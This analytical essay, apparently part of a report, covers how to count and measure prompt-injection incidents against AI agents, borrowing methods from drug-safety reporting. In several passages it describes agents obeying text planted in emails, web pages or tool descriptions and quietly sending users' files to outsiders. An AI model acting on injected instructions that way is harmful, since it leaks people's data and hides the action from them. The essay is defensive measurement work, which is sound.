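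One of the researchers then read 30 random incidents and agreed with the labels for attacker and root cause in all 30, though a person who sees a label before judging a case may be inclined to accept it. In a stricter check, GPT-5.6-luna relabeled the 72 cases of harm in the wild without seeing the existing labels. Its labels matched the existing ones in 66 cases for whether an attacker was present (kappa 0.68) and in 55 for root cause (kappa 0.70). The same model had settled the earlier disagreements, so it was partly checking its own decisions, and a different reader might have agreed less often.

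The count of two prompt injections in the wild could easily change, because there were 17 disagreements about root cause and relabelling one case would raise or lower the count by half. The count also depends on how the causes are defined. The labelling guide assigns a case to "untrusted component" if a tool was malicious or changed after the user approved it, even though some such tools work by placing instructions in a description that the agent reads. A broader definition of prompt injection would also include those cases.

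The main contrast holds despite these doubts. Ten of the 72 harms in the wild involved an attacker, so the share caused by prompt injection would be at most 14%, compared with 85% among the demonstrations. Many labels would have to be wrong to close that gap.

The mix of cases in a catalogue also depends on how its makers searched. Wang and colleagues found 90 cases without an attacker among their 199. They report that another catalogue, the Agent Incident Registry, had 92 safety failures without an attacker among 487 records. The two projects used different definitions, but generalizing to all AI agents from one proportion would give a very different view of the threat than generalizing from the other.

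### Whether to count demonstrations

A single total would make prompt injection the leading cause in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, at 41% of cases. A company that divided its security budget by that figure would spend heavily on detecting injected instructions and too little on preventing its own agents from deleting the wrong database. The share would also rise when researchers published more demonstrations of prompt injection. Another 50 next month would raise it from 41% to 53%, even if attackers did nothing new.

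Atherton and McGregor keep demonstrations out of the incident collection because they want it to document consequences. They warn against a threshold so low that every software defect becomes an incident. They also don't want to limit the collection to severe injuries, and an attack that nearly harmed a real target can qualify. This is a sensible rule for a collection whose users want to know what AI systems have done to people.

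Leaving out demonstrations altogether would remove 76 of the 82 prompt injection cases in Wang and colleagues' catalogue. It would also exclude EchoLeak, which its discoverers reported before anyone was known to have been harmed by it. Security teams need this information early because a demonstration can show them which permissions to remove before attackers exploit them.

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of submissions from the AI Incident Database's first two years that failed the test for incidents but still showed where AI could cause harm. The paper proposes keeping these as "issues" and points to similar practices in aviation and computer security. Keeping both incidents and issues, with separate totals, is better than mixing them or discarding one.

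The Cline case shows how the separate category for issues can help. Adnan Khan's demonstration was public for eight days before the unauthorised package appeared. Under the database's current rules, his post would at first have been classed as an issue, and it is now one of the reports attached to the incident. Someone who followed only incidents would have had no warning during those eight days, when other projects with a similar agent could have switched it off.

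## Missing reports, stimulated reports and unknown exposure

Suppose a registry receives 10 reports of AI assistants obeying injected text in one quarter and 60 in the next. It would be natural to conclude that the assistants have become six times as dangerous. But the number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × event rate × probability of reporting

Exposure here is the number of agent sessions that read untrusted content. The event rate is the share of those sessions in which the agent complied. The probability of reporting is the share of those events that somebody reports to the registry. An invented example shows how the reports can rise sixfold while the event rate stays flat:

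| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions that read untrusted content | 10 million | 20 million | ×2 |
| Events per million sessions | 20 | 20 | none |
| Events | 200 | 400 | ×2 |
| Share of events reported | 5% | 15% | ×3 |
| Reports | 10 | 60 | ×6 |

The risk per session is the same in both quarters. Events doubled because people used the assistants twice as much, and the rest of the increase in reports comes from greater willingness to report. Dividing by exposure removes only part of the error. Reports per million sessions rise from 1 to 3, so an analyst who knew the exposure exactly would still wrongly conclude that risk had tripled. The identity also assumes that each report is true and appears once, so duplicates and mistaken reports push the count up further.

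The calculation works for self-driving cars. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) uses crash reports that US law requires from operators, so the probability of reporting should be high and fairly stable. Reports nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven more than tripled, from 57 million to 187 million miles, so reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, partly from milestones announced by the operator Waymo, but the rate would still have fallen unless that estimate is far too high.

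For prompt injection, outsiders don't know how much exposure there is or how likely an incident is to be reported. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 model developers on transparency. The developers scored lowest, 15% on average, on information about how people use their models. Even the number of users would be a poor substitute for exposure. If Maria's firm lets its email assistant read a shared mailbox that receives mail from strangers, exposure rises even though the number of users stays the same.

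### How many reports go missing

To measure underreporting, researchers need a more thorough count of the same events. In medicine, they can monitor a group of patients closely, record the adverse reactions, and check how many reached the reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of unreported reactions was 94%, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%.

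The studies vary too widely for their median to serve as a correction factor. If 94% of events are missing, each report stands for about 17 events, but at 82% it stands for fewer than 6, and at 98% for 50. The correction therefore varies ninefold within the middle half of the studies, and a quarter of the studies found an even higher percentage missing. These figures also come from doctors and hospitals that had a reporting system and usually knew which drug a patient had taken, so there is no reason to expect the same percentage for email assistants.

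Serious reactions don't reliably get reported either. In five general-practice studies, a median of 95% of all reactions and 80% of the more serious ones went unreported. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%, and across 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, it was 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases over six years. An Australian hospital, however, had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions in 81 patients. A correction factor for missing reports from one of these places would be badly wrong in the other.

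The British physician William Inman attributed missing reports of adverse drug reactions to what he called the seven deadly sins, including complacency about the safety of approved drugs, fear of a lawsuit, guilt about harming a patient, ignorance of what to report, diffidence about reporting a mere suspicion, and lethargy. Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues reviewed the research in 2009 and found that doctors' knowledge and attitudes were strongly related to underreporting. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, updated that review with studies published between 2007 and 2021 and found that little had changed. About a third of the studies mentioned the belief that it is nearly impossible to tell whether a drug caused a reaction, and 9.2% mentioned the lack of feedback. Two new reasons were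 concerns about confidentiality and the lack of a duty to report.

### Where a case drops out

Most of these reasons concern a doctor who has noticed something and decides not to report it. In prompt injection, many cases probably disappear earlier. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel of six filters, and Maria's case could drop out at any of them:

| Filter | How Maria's case could drop out |
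|---|---|
| Detection | The assistant forwards the payroll file and shows her a normal summary |
| Attribution | She learns of the leak but blames a stolen password |
| Recording | The vendor kept no log of the session, and the email has gone |
| Disclosure and reporting | Her employer fears claims from staff and tells nobody |
| Capture | She posts about it, but no journalist or database contributor sees the post |
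| Scope | The database requires proof of harm, and nobody can show that an outsider opened the file |

The losses compound, so if each of the six filters let half of the cases through, only one case in 64 would reach the incident database. Nobody has measured the actual pass rates for prompt injection, and they probably differ greatly between kinds of harm. A deleted database almost always passes the first filter, but a copied file may hardly ever do so.

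Each kind of loss needs its own remedy. A shorter form or a promise of feedback might persuade a busy administrator to report, but a victim who never noticed the attack still can't report it. A deployer that fears liability may respond to confidentiality or legal protection. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting vaccine reactions is mandatory. They expect reporting to work better when those who report share an interest in fixing the problem, or when a safe harbour protects them from penalties. They also note that organisations must be able to monitor for the event. A company that keeps no record of its agents' tool calls can have nothing to report, however strong its incentive.

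A vendor may also know about an event but classify it as expected behaviour. GitHub first dismissed one of the coding-agent attacks described earlier as a "known issue". If a vendor considers following injected text a general limitation of the technology, its support staff may close the complaint without passing it to anyone who counts security events. A registry could reduce this undercount by asking vendors for the number of such complaints, including those closed as expected behaviour.

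### When publicity produces the reports

Reports can also increase when the harm does not. In drug safety, the *Weber effect* is a rise in reports during a drug's first two years on the market, followed by a decline. *Notoriety bias* is a rise in reports after publicity about a particular harm. Reports about similar drugs may then rise too, which is called the *ripple effect*. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* lists all three among the influences on a report database.

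There is only weak evidence for a general Weber effect, in which reports about a drug rise for about two years after launch and then fall. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) examined reports to the FDA on 62 drugs the agency approved between 2006 and 2010. According to FiercePharma's *side-effect reports on new meds keep a steady pace*, reports rose from quarter to quarter after launch, without the expected collapse after two years. *Diverging Safety Signals*, which covers three European treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, found the Weber pattern in only one. Even for that drug, reports might have declined because patients switched to another treatment, which would reduce exposure without changing the probability of reporting.

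*Stimulated reporting* (2014) tests whether FDA safety alerts cause a rise in reports. It compares each real alert with a sham one, a date on which the FDA had issued no warning. In the short term, reports rose by at least 1% for 21 of 100 drugs after the real alert and for 25 after the sham alert. Over a longer period, they rose by that much for 24 of 91 drugs after the real alert and for 28 after the sham alert. Without the sham dates, the 21 short-term increases would have looked like the result of the alerts.

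But an overall comparison can miss an increase in one kind of report. If a drug has 1,000 reports a quarter and 4 of them concern the harm named in an alert, tripling those 4 to 12 raises the total by only 0.8%. *Stimulated Reporting*, by Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, lists drugs for which reports of the named harm appeared to rise sharply, mostly heart and blood-vessel problems, but also suicidality and hostility. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, a healthcare informatics company. Its press release on the Weber study said the work "debunks" a widely cited limitation of the FDA's data (AdverseEvents, 2014). The company probably had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the sham dates are still a good control.

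Lawsuits can have a similar effect. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes a disagreement about reports that lawyers submit. One study had found that such reports did not meaningfully distort known signals for two drugs in high-profile litigation. Two FDA officials replied that these reports can affect the detection of signals. Both could be right, since the study's result may not apply to other drugs or new signals.

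Prompt injection has several possible sources of stimulated reporting:

- **Named attacks.** A memorable name such as EchoLeak gives users something to suspect and search for, and reports about other email assistants may rise too.
- **Conferences.** Researchers may hold back findings for a conference, so a cluster of reports can reflect its date.
- **Bounties.** A reward attracts demonstrations of the attacks it covers. Raising the payment or changing the rules can alter the count within weeks.
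- **Vendor publicity.** News coverage of a finding such as Google's web scan may lead readers to report odd behaviour that they would previously have ignored.

The strength of these effects is unknown, and the drug studies give reason not to assume that every spike after an announcement is artificial. Analysts can test each spike if the registry records when each event happened, when the report arrived and what prompted it. Suppose a vendor names an attack on 1 June and 30 reports arrive that month. If 24 of them describe events from before June, the publicity mostly prompted reports of older events. Investigators still need those reports, but they should not be charted as June events. Analysts can also compare the change after the announcement with changes after randomly chosen dates, as in the study of FDA alerts.

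### Why there are so few recorded victims

The catalogue by Wang and colleagues contains 76 demonstrations of prompt injection and two cases of harm in the wild. Both biases probably widen this gap, because bounties and conferences bring demonstrations into public view, while a real victim may never notice the attack. The low number of victims still needs an explanation, however.

There is good evidence that successful injections are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found injected text on about one web page in 124,000, and models complied with it in 1.6% of their test runs. If agents read pages at random, a billion page reads would lead to about 125 cases of compliance, most of which would result in nonsense. Only about 1% of the injected texts were meant to obtain secrets or contained destructive commands, so one or two of the 125 cases would involve one of these texts.

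Many people also have reasons to look for victims. A security company would get a lot of attention for reporting the first well-documented theft through a popular assistant. Yet Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against the ad-checking agents it studied, and Sophos found few AI-related cases of any kind in a year of investigations. Wang and colleagues found 62 cases of harm in the wild with no attacker, so reporting evidently works for some failures of AI agents. If successful prompt injection were common and caused similar harm, we would expect some of the same users, journalists and companies to have reported it.

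The argument is weakest on that last condition. Data loss was the most common harm in the wild, with 32 of the 72 cases, and the owner of a wiped database usually notices. Only 10 cases disclosed data, compared with 44 of the 76 prompt injection demonstrations. An attacker who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may learn of the theft months later or never.

The calculation for the public web also leaves out the most worrying attacks, because it uses only text that anyone can find, aimed at any model that reads it. A competent attacker would test an email against a particular assistant and send it to people with valuable files. No web scan would find that email, and the public competition described earlier showed that an attack can succeed without leaving any sign in the agent's answer.

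The growth of the catalogue doesn't settle the matter either. Cases with an attacker rose from 50 in 2025 to 59 in the first ten months of 2026, while cases without one rose from 13 to 77. But 88 of the 109 cases with an attacker are demonstrations, so their number mostly reflects what researchers chose to publish. Their slower growth may therefore not mean that defences against attackers were improving as use grew.

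The evidence as a whole makes it fairly likely that prompt injection rarely causes conspicuous harm, such as mass file deletion or large visible payments. It does not support a similar conclusion about the quiet copying of data from private accounts.

Providers could answer much of the question by auditing a random sample of sessions in which an agent read untrusted content. Reviewers would look for actions that the user had not requested, such as sending a file to an address that appears only in a retrieved document. If they found no cases in a million sessions, the Wilson formula used earlier for replications would give an upper bound of about 3.8 cases per million. For a product with a billion such sessions a month, that still allows up to about 3,800 cases a month. Reviewers might also miss cases, so the provider could add simulated attacks to copies of real sessions and measure the share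 that reviewers catch.

Decoy files offer a second test that does not require reading users' sessions. A company can place a fake password where its agent can find it and set an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to log in with it. An alarm would reveal a theft that no user had noticed, and the agent's log could then show whether injected text was the cause. If the audits and decoys revealed very few incidents over many sessions, there would be a much stronger case that incidents are rare. If they regularly revealed unreported incidents, the public count would be small mainly because incidents go unnoticed or unreported.

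### A narrower question and the option to abstain

Until such data exist, analysts have to work with public sources. Mengesha and colleagues propose a procedure for using them without treating a count as a rate. It begins with a structured question, which they call SORT, that specifies the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe.

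For Maria's assistant, the question might be how many email assistants that can forward messages (subject), in sessions where they read mail from outside the organisation (opportunity), are led by text in that mail to send data to someone the user did not authorise (risk event) per quarter (timeframe). This excludes demonstrations on test accounts, chatbots without tools, and web pages that no agent read. Counting these cases requires session logs.

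The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available tier of evidence:

1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly.
2. The analyst combines partial sources into an estimate.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the plausible range covers more than two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) or the experts cannot agree.

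The less certain of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate for each period, and the changes in that rate and in exposure place the problem in one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Harm per exposure | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat | Urgent investigation and possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising | Continued monitoring |
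| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling | Protection for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat | Maintain current measures |

If the evidence supports none of these, the result is "unclassifiable". To show how close a case is to the boundaries, the procedure gives every estimate a margin of error, repeatedly draws random values from within those margins, and records how often each trajectory comes up.

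In their main worked example, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of harmful conversations rose, but their share fell from 60% to 33%. The random draws gave "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%.

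That improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's published figures for its own models and the assumption that they also apply to other companies' chatbots. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by a share of undesirable responses taken from those figures, so when they divided harm by exposure, the number of conversations cancelled out. A similar estimate for prompt injection would probably multiply agent sessions by a success rate from a vendor's tests, and any difference between those tests and real attacks would carry over into the estimate.

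The same example shows why people should read the entries behind database counts. A language model searching the AI Incident Database found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that the 2024 entries covered 2 harmful conversations and the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Two reports about many users or chatbots accounted for nearly all of the increase. A prompt injection registry would have the same problem if it counted a scan of thousands of web pages together with individual victims.

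In a comparison of two periods, missing reports cancel out of the trend only if the same share of events, say 5%, reaches the database in both. In the example at the start of this section, that share tripled, so the procedure would have classed the product as escalating although its event rate was flat. An analyst should therefore treat a change in bounty rules or a burst of publicity as a reason to widen the margin of error or abstain.

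Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate harm is especially hard to classify, because attackers do not declare their activity and failed attacks go unreported. They abstained from classifying AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. In data from the telecommunications company Verizon, confirmed breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50 between two years, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The counts for large firms were small, and the contributing organisations change from year to year. Nearly all the recorded incidents at large firms were breaches, so unsuccessful attacks probably never reached the dataset.

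Prompt injection would also be "unclassifiable" today. The procedure doesn't draw a trend from a database if either period has fewer than three full matches, and Wang and colleagues found two cases of harm in the wild over almost two years. Combining partial sources doesn't solve this, because the scans cover public pages and the question concerns private mail. Using the number of people with an assistant as the exposure would produce a classification, but Mengesha and colleagues criticise the same shortcut in their example of voice-clone fraud, where it counts everyone who could be a target instead of those whom attackers targeted. "Unclassifiable" is more useful here because it shows that the missing quantity is the number of sessions in which an assistant reads hostile text.

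### Declaring a phase

A related proposal borrows from how health agencies describe epidemics when case counts are unreliable. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines six phases for a type of incident. It can have no evidence of occurring, be rare, expand rapidly without effective controls, become endemic (continuing at a steady level) without effective controls, remain endemic but under control, or become rare because the controls work.

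Their statistical model is meant to correct for each part of the reporting identity. It shifts reports back towards the date of the event, divides by a measure of exposure, and uses Google search interest to adjust for publicity. Other software then searches the corrected series for breaks and recurring patterns. A real wave of attacks would also make people search for information, so the publicity adjustment can remove part of the real increase.

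Self-driving cars again provide a check on the results, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays raised it to at most 0.199. The phases derived from the two sources agreed in 15.3% of 85 months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.062, barely better than guessing.

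The news-based series had no incidents in more than half of those months, although the companies reported at least one collision every month from January 2019. It also missed three of the five points at which the collision series changed level. This is some of the most direct evidence that a news-based database can fail to show whether a problem is growing, even for an industry that gets heavy coverage. A file leaked in private by an assistant should be even harder to track through the news than a car crash, which happens on a public road and often has witnesses.

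Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should declare the phase, using the statistics as one input. They tried this themselves, using the incident reports to identify when companies had expanded or stopped their services. Two of their dates, June 2022 and October 2023, are within about six months of changes in the collision series. This is encouraging, but they had already seen the collision data. A fairer test would give the news reports to several independent panels of experts who had not seen the official figures, then compare the panels' conclusions.

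Abraham and colleagues' second example concerns deepfakes, for which no official count exists. The model showed a lasting rise in March 2022. This result survived many changes to the model's settings, so it does not depend on one arbitrary choice, but every version used the same news-based incidents. They estimated exposure roughly, from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub. The full set of rules classed the later period as endemic and mitigated, but they changed this to unmitigated because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the underlying risk. The final classification therefore depended on their judgement about whether the risk had been mitigated, which is what matters most to a policymaker.

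For prompt injection, the public record of victims would suggest the "rare" phase, but it would look the same if many thefts had gone unnoticed. A panel should be able to decline to choose a phase, as in Mengesha and colleagues' procedure, and should say which observation would change its mind. It could also make separate declarations for visible harm and data disclosure, because the evidence for visible harm is much better.

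### Estimating what two lists miss

*Capture-recapture* is a method for estimating the number of cases that nobody recorded. To count fish, for example, ecologists catch and mark some, release them, and later catch a second group. If a fifth of the second group have marks, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of the population.

Two incident databases can take the place of the two catches. Suppose the first contains 60 cases, the second contains 40, and 12 appear in both. The second database has found 12 of the first one's 60 cases, or 20%. If it finds 20% of all cases, its 40 entries imply a total of 200. In general,

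N = n₁n₂/m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases in the two databases, m is the number they share, and N is the estimated total. The databases contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different cases, so about 112 would be missing from both. With only 12 shared cases, chance leaves a wide margin. A standard correction for small samples gives an estimate of about 190, with a 95% interval from roughly 120 to 265.

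The calculation assumes that a case in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Databases that draw on the same news violate this assumption. Suppose there are 200 cases, but newspapers cover only 100 of them. One database records 60 of those 100 and the other independently records 40. They will share about 24 cases, so the formula gives 60 × 40/24 = 100. This is the number of cases in the news, and it leaves out the 100 that newspapers didn't cover.

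This problem affects the two best-known public collections. Mengesha and colleagues judge that the sources of the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably overlap substantially. In addition, 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, and most of these contributors find incidents by reading about them. A widely reported attack is therefore likely to reach both collections, while an obscure one may reach neither. This makes the shared number m too high and the estimated total too low.

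Other errors push the estimate upwards. If an analyst fails to recognise that two entries describe the same event, m is too small. Missing 3 of the 12 matches in the example would raise the estimate from 200 to 267. This is a real risk for prompt injection, because one database may name the product, another the model, and a third only the company that suffered the loss. The OECD's monitor can also split one event into several entries when news coverage continues for more than four days, which inflates the list and therefore the estimated total.

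Pairing a public database with a confidential one, such as MITRE's, would reduce the dependence on news but could introduce the opposite bias, because a company that has reported an attack confidentially may try to keep it out of the press. If that halved the overlap from 12 to 6, the estimate would double to 400. The method is useless with only the two known victims in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, since one match more or less would greatly change the estimate, and with no matches the formula divides by zero.

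Lists that depend on victims noticing cannot include thefts that nobody noticed, so at least one of the lists has to find cases another way, such as the random audit of agent sessions described above. If an audit found 40 cases and a public registry already had 2 of them, the registry would be receiving about 5% of the events that such an audit can detect. This would directly estimate the probability of reporting, in much the same way as the studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed.

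## Comparing products with disproportionality analysis

An audit of agent sessions requires a vendor's cooperation. From its own reports alone, a registry can test whether prompt injection makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of reports on other products. Drug regulators call this test disproportionality analysis and run it on databases that also lack exposure figures.

Raw counts are a poor way to compare products. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a veterinary commentary, gives an example from human medicine, where there were 727 reports of adverse reactions to paracetamol in 2024 and 10 for the anti-inflammatory drug meloxicam. Many more people take paracetamol, so the counts don't mean it is 72 times as dangerous. Disproportionality analysis instead compares the share of each product's reports that describe a given reaction. If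 liver damage makes up 30% of the reports about one drug and 5% of the reports about all others, the difference is worth investigating however many people take the drug.

### The table and three measures

The analyst sorts every report by product and by event. The invented registry below holds 2,000 reports about AI agents. An injection report describes an agent that complied with injected text in real use, and the rest describe other failures, such as deleting the wrong folder.

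| | Injection reports | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 60 (a) | 140 (b) | 200 |
| All other products | 240 (c) | 1,560 (d) | 1,800 |
| Total | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) divides A's injection reports by its other reports, does the same for the rest of the database, and compares the two:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad/bc = (60 × 1,560) / (140 × 240) = 2.79

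Liang (2025), in *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)*, a study of drugs and muscle breakdown, gives the usual 95% confidence interval:

exp( ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) )

The interval for product A runs from 2.00 to 3.88. Small counts widen the interval most. Product A has 60 injection reports, and the 1/60 term makes up more than half of the sum under the square root, so the precision depends mainly on that count.

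The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) uses shares instead of odds. Injection makes up 30% of A's reports and 13.3% of everyone else's:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 0.300 / 0.133 = 2.25

*A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) defines the ratio the other way round, as A's share of the injection reports divided by its share of the other reports, which gives 2.43 on the same data. The odds ratio is 2.79 whichever way it is calculated.

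The *information component* (IC) compares the observed count with the count to expect if product and event were unrelated. A accounts for a tenth of all reports, so it should account for about a tenth of the 300 injection reports:

E = (a + b)(a + c) / N = 200 × 300 / 2,000 = 30

IC = log₂[ (a + ½) / (E + ½) ] = log₂(60.5 / 30.5) = 0.99

An IC of 0 means that the database holds as many such reports as expected, and each additional point means twice as many. The added halves are a form of *shrinkage*, which pulls estimates from sparse data towards zero, as Reps, Garibaldi and colleagues (2013) explain in *Comparing Data-mining Algorithms Developed for Longitudinal Observational Databases*. If an analyst expects 0.1 reports and finds one, or expects 10 and finds 100, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 10 in both cases. With the halves added, the ratios become 2.5 and 9.6, which better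 reflects how little a single report can show.

*Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, gives an approximation for the lower end of the IC's 95% interval:

IC − 3.3 × (a + ½)^(−1/2) − 2 × (a + ½)^(−3/2)

For product A this is 0.56. For the single report it is about −2.5, so that report alone would not stand out.

### What a threshold decides

Applying a signal threshold to these numbers produces a list of pairs for people to investigate. *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment* requires at least three reports, an odds ratio whose interval lies wholly above 1, and a PRR of at least 2 with a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts in the table depart from those expected by chance. The usual threshold for the IC is a lower limit above 0. Product A passes all of these tests, with a chi-squared value of 39, but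 it would fail Liang's screen, which required more than 100 reports of the event for each drug.

Passing a threshold is weak evidence of how dangerous a product is. *Mining for Adverse Drug Events with Formal Concept Analysis* (Estacio-Moreno, Toussaint and Bousquet, 2009) applied the UK regulator's thresholds to 3,249 French reports and found 360 drug-event pairs. Doctors already knew about 61 of the 95 pairs it reviewed, and the other 34 needed further investigation.

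A lower threshold catches more real problems but produces more false alarms. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off for 69 new drugs. The IC flagged half of the reactions that the FDA later added to the drugs' labels, and the paper's figures imply that it also flagged about a quarter of the drug-reaction pairs used as negatives. The paper also cites a comparison across several databases in which the choice of threshold often affected performance more than the formula did.

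Testing many pairs adds false alarms by chance, which analysts can reduce with a correction like the one Wang and colleagues applied to their replications. A yes-or-no list of signals also leaves out information, such as how precise each estimate is. Tan and colleagues compare two pairs that both count as signals and have an estimated strength of 1.5, but one has an interval of 1.05 to 4.95 and the other has a much more precise interval of 1.45 to 1.65.

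### One database, three verdicts

Product A looks bad on every measure so far. Then somebody reads its 60 injection reports and finds that 40 of them repeat a case that was in the news, which customers, journalists and two security firms had each reported. The analyst deletes the 40 repeats and keeps the original.

Next she looks at the comparison group. One product in it, B, supplied 200 of the 240 injection reports and only 100 of the other reports. She runs the test again without B.

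| Data | A: injection / other | Comparison: injection / other | ROR (95% interval) | PRR | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As received | 60 / 140 | 240 / 1,560 | 2.79 (2.00 to 3.88) | 2.25 | 0.99 |
| Without the 40 repeats | 20 / 140 | 240 / 1,560 | 0.93 (0.57 to 1.51) | 0.94 | −0.08 |
| Also without product B | 20 / 140 | 40 / 1,460 | 5.21 (2.97 to 9.17) | 4.69 | 1.71 |

The first verdict was wrong because the interval formula treats every report as separate evidence. Forty copies of one story therefore made A look risky and the estimate look precise.

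The second verdict is arithmetically correct but easy to misread. Injection accounts for 12.5% of A's remaining reports, close to the 13.3% in the comparison group. But that average is high only because of B, and without B the share among the other products is 2.7%. This is called *masking*, and it happens when a product with very many reports of an event raises the background level so that other products with the same problem no longer stand out. Liang warns that statins, which are well known for damaging muscle, can mask other drugs that do the same.

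So A and B should both be investigated, starting with B. If the registry had published only the 0.93, A's customers might have taken it as reassurance. That would have been a mistake even without masking, because the interval extends to 1.51 and a lack of disproportion is not evidence of safety.

Removing products from the comparison group also gives the analyst room to bias the result. A rival of A could try several exclusions and publish the result that makes A look worst. A registry should set the exclusion rule before looking at the results, such as dropping, one at a time, each product that supplies more than a fifth of the injection reports. It should then publish the results with and without each of those products.

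### When two reports are one case

The 40 repeats were easy to find because somebody read all 60 reports. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, held 44 million reports in January 2026. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) defines duplicates as unlinked reports of the same case, in a specific patient at a certain time. A doctor and a patient may both report a reaction, or a follow-up may arrive without a link to the first report. Published case studies are especially prone to duplication because many organisations read the same journals and each submits the case.

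The easiest duplicates to find share a case number. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* describes removing 3.4 million of 21.6 million records from the FDA's database by keeping one record per case. Duplicates with different numbers are harder to find. One common rule merges reports that agree on country, sex, age, date, drugs and events. But *A Standardized Dataset of a Spontaneous Adverse Event Reporting System* notes that about 65% of the FDA's cases come from the United States and 54% concern women, so agreement on country and sex is weak evidence that two reports are duplicates.

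VigiBase uses a program called vigiMatch, which weighs the evidence instead. Barrett and colleagues' new version works in three steps:

1. It considers only pairs of reports that share at least one drug and one broad class of reaction.
2. It scores how well the two reports agree on age, sex, dates, drugs and reactions. A match on a rarely reported drug earns more than a match on paracetamol. Missing information generally earns nothing.
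3. It adds up the weighted scores and flags the pair if the total passes a threshold.

A doctor checked 100 pairs of drug reports flagged by the new version of the duplicate-detection program and judged 54 to be true duplicates, compared with 41 of 100 for the older version. For vaccine reports, 92 of 100 pairs flagged by the new version were correct. The new version found between 40% and 86% of the known duplicates in different test sets of drug reports. Because nearly half of the flagged drug pairs were wrong, such a program should suggest duplicates to a person and not delete them.

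Duplicate detection can wrongly delete separate reports. A vaccination campaign gives the same product to similar people in the same week, so their reports look alike. In one African country, the older version of vigiMatch, a duplicate detection program, would have cut 19,042 reports to 13,363, but none of the 15 flagged pairs that a doctor checked was a duplicate. The new version, which accounts for each country's usual drugs and reactions, would have kept 18,756.

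Prompt injection has the same problem, but worse. An attacker can send one template to a thousand mailboxes, and the victims' reports will then contain the same unusual sentence. A program that gives extra weight to rare matches would treat that sentence as strong evidence that the reports describe a single case, when it only suggests that the attacks share a source. Software for detecting duplicates should instead compare details specific to the victim, such as the deployment, the time of the session and the actions the agent took.

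A workable definition of a case is one deployment, one piece of injected text, and everything the agent did because of it. If Maria's assistant saves the instruction in memory and forwards a second file on Tuesday, that belongs to Monday's case. If another firm receives the same email and its assistant complies, that is a new case. Cases that share a template form a *campaign*, which the registry should number separately. A report that "hundreds of customers" were hit describes a campaign but, like a report of unnamed patients, adds no cases.

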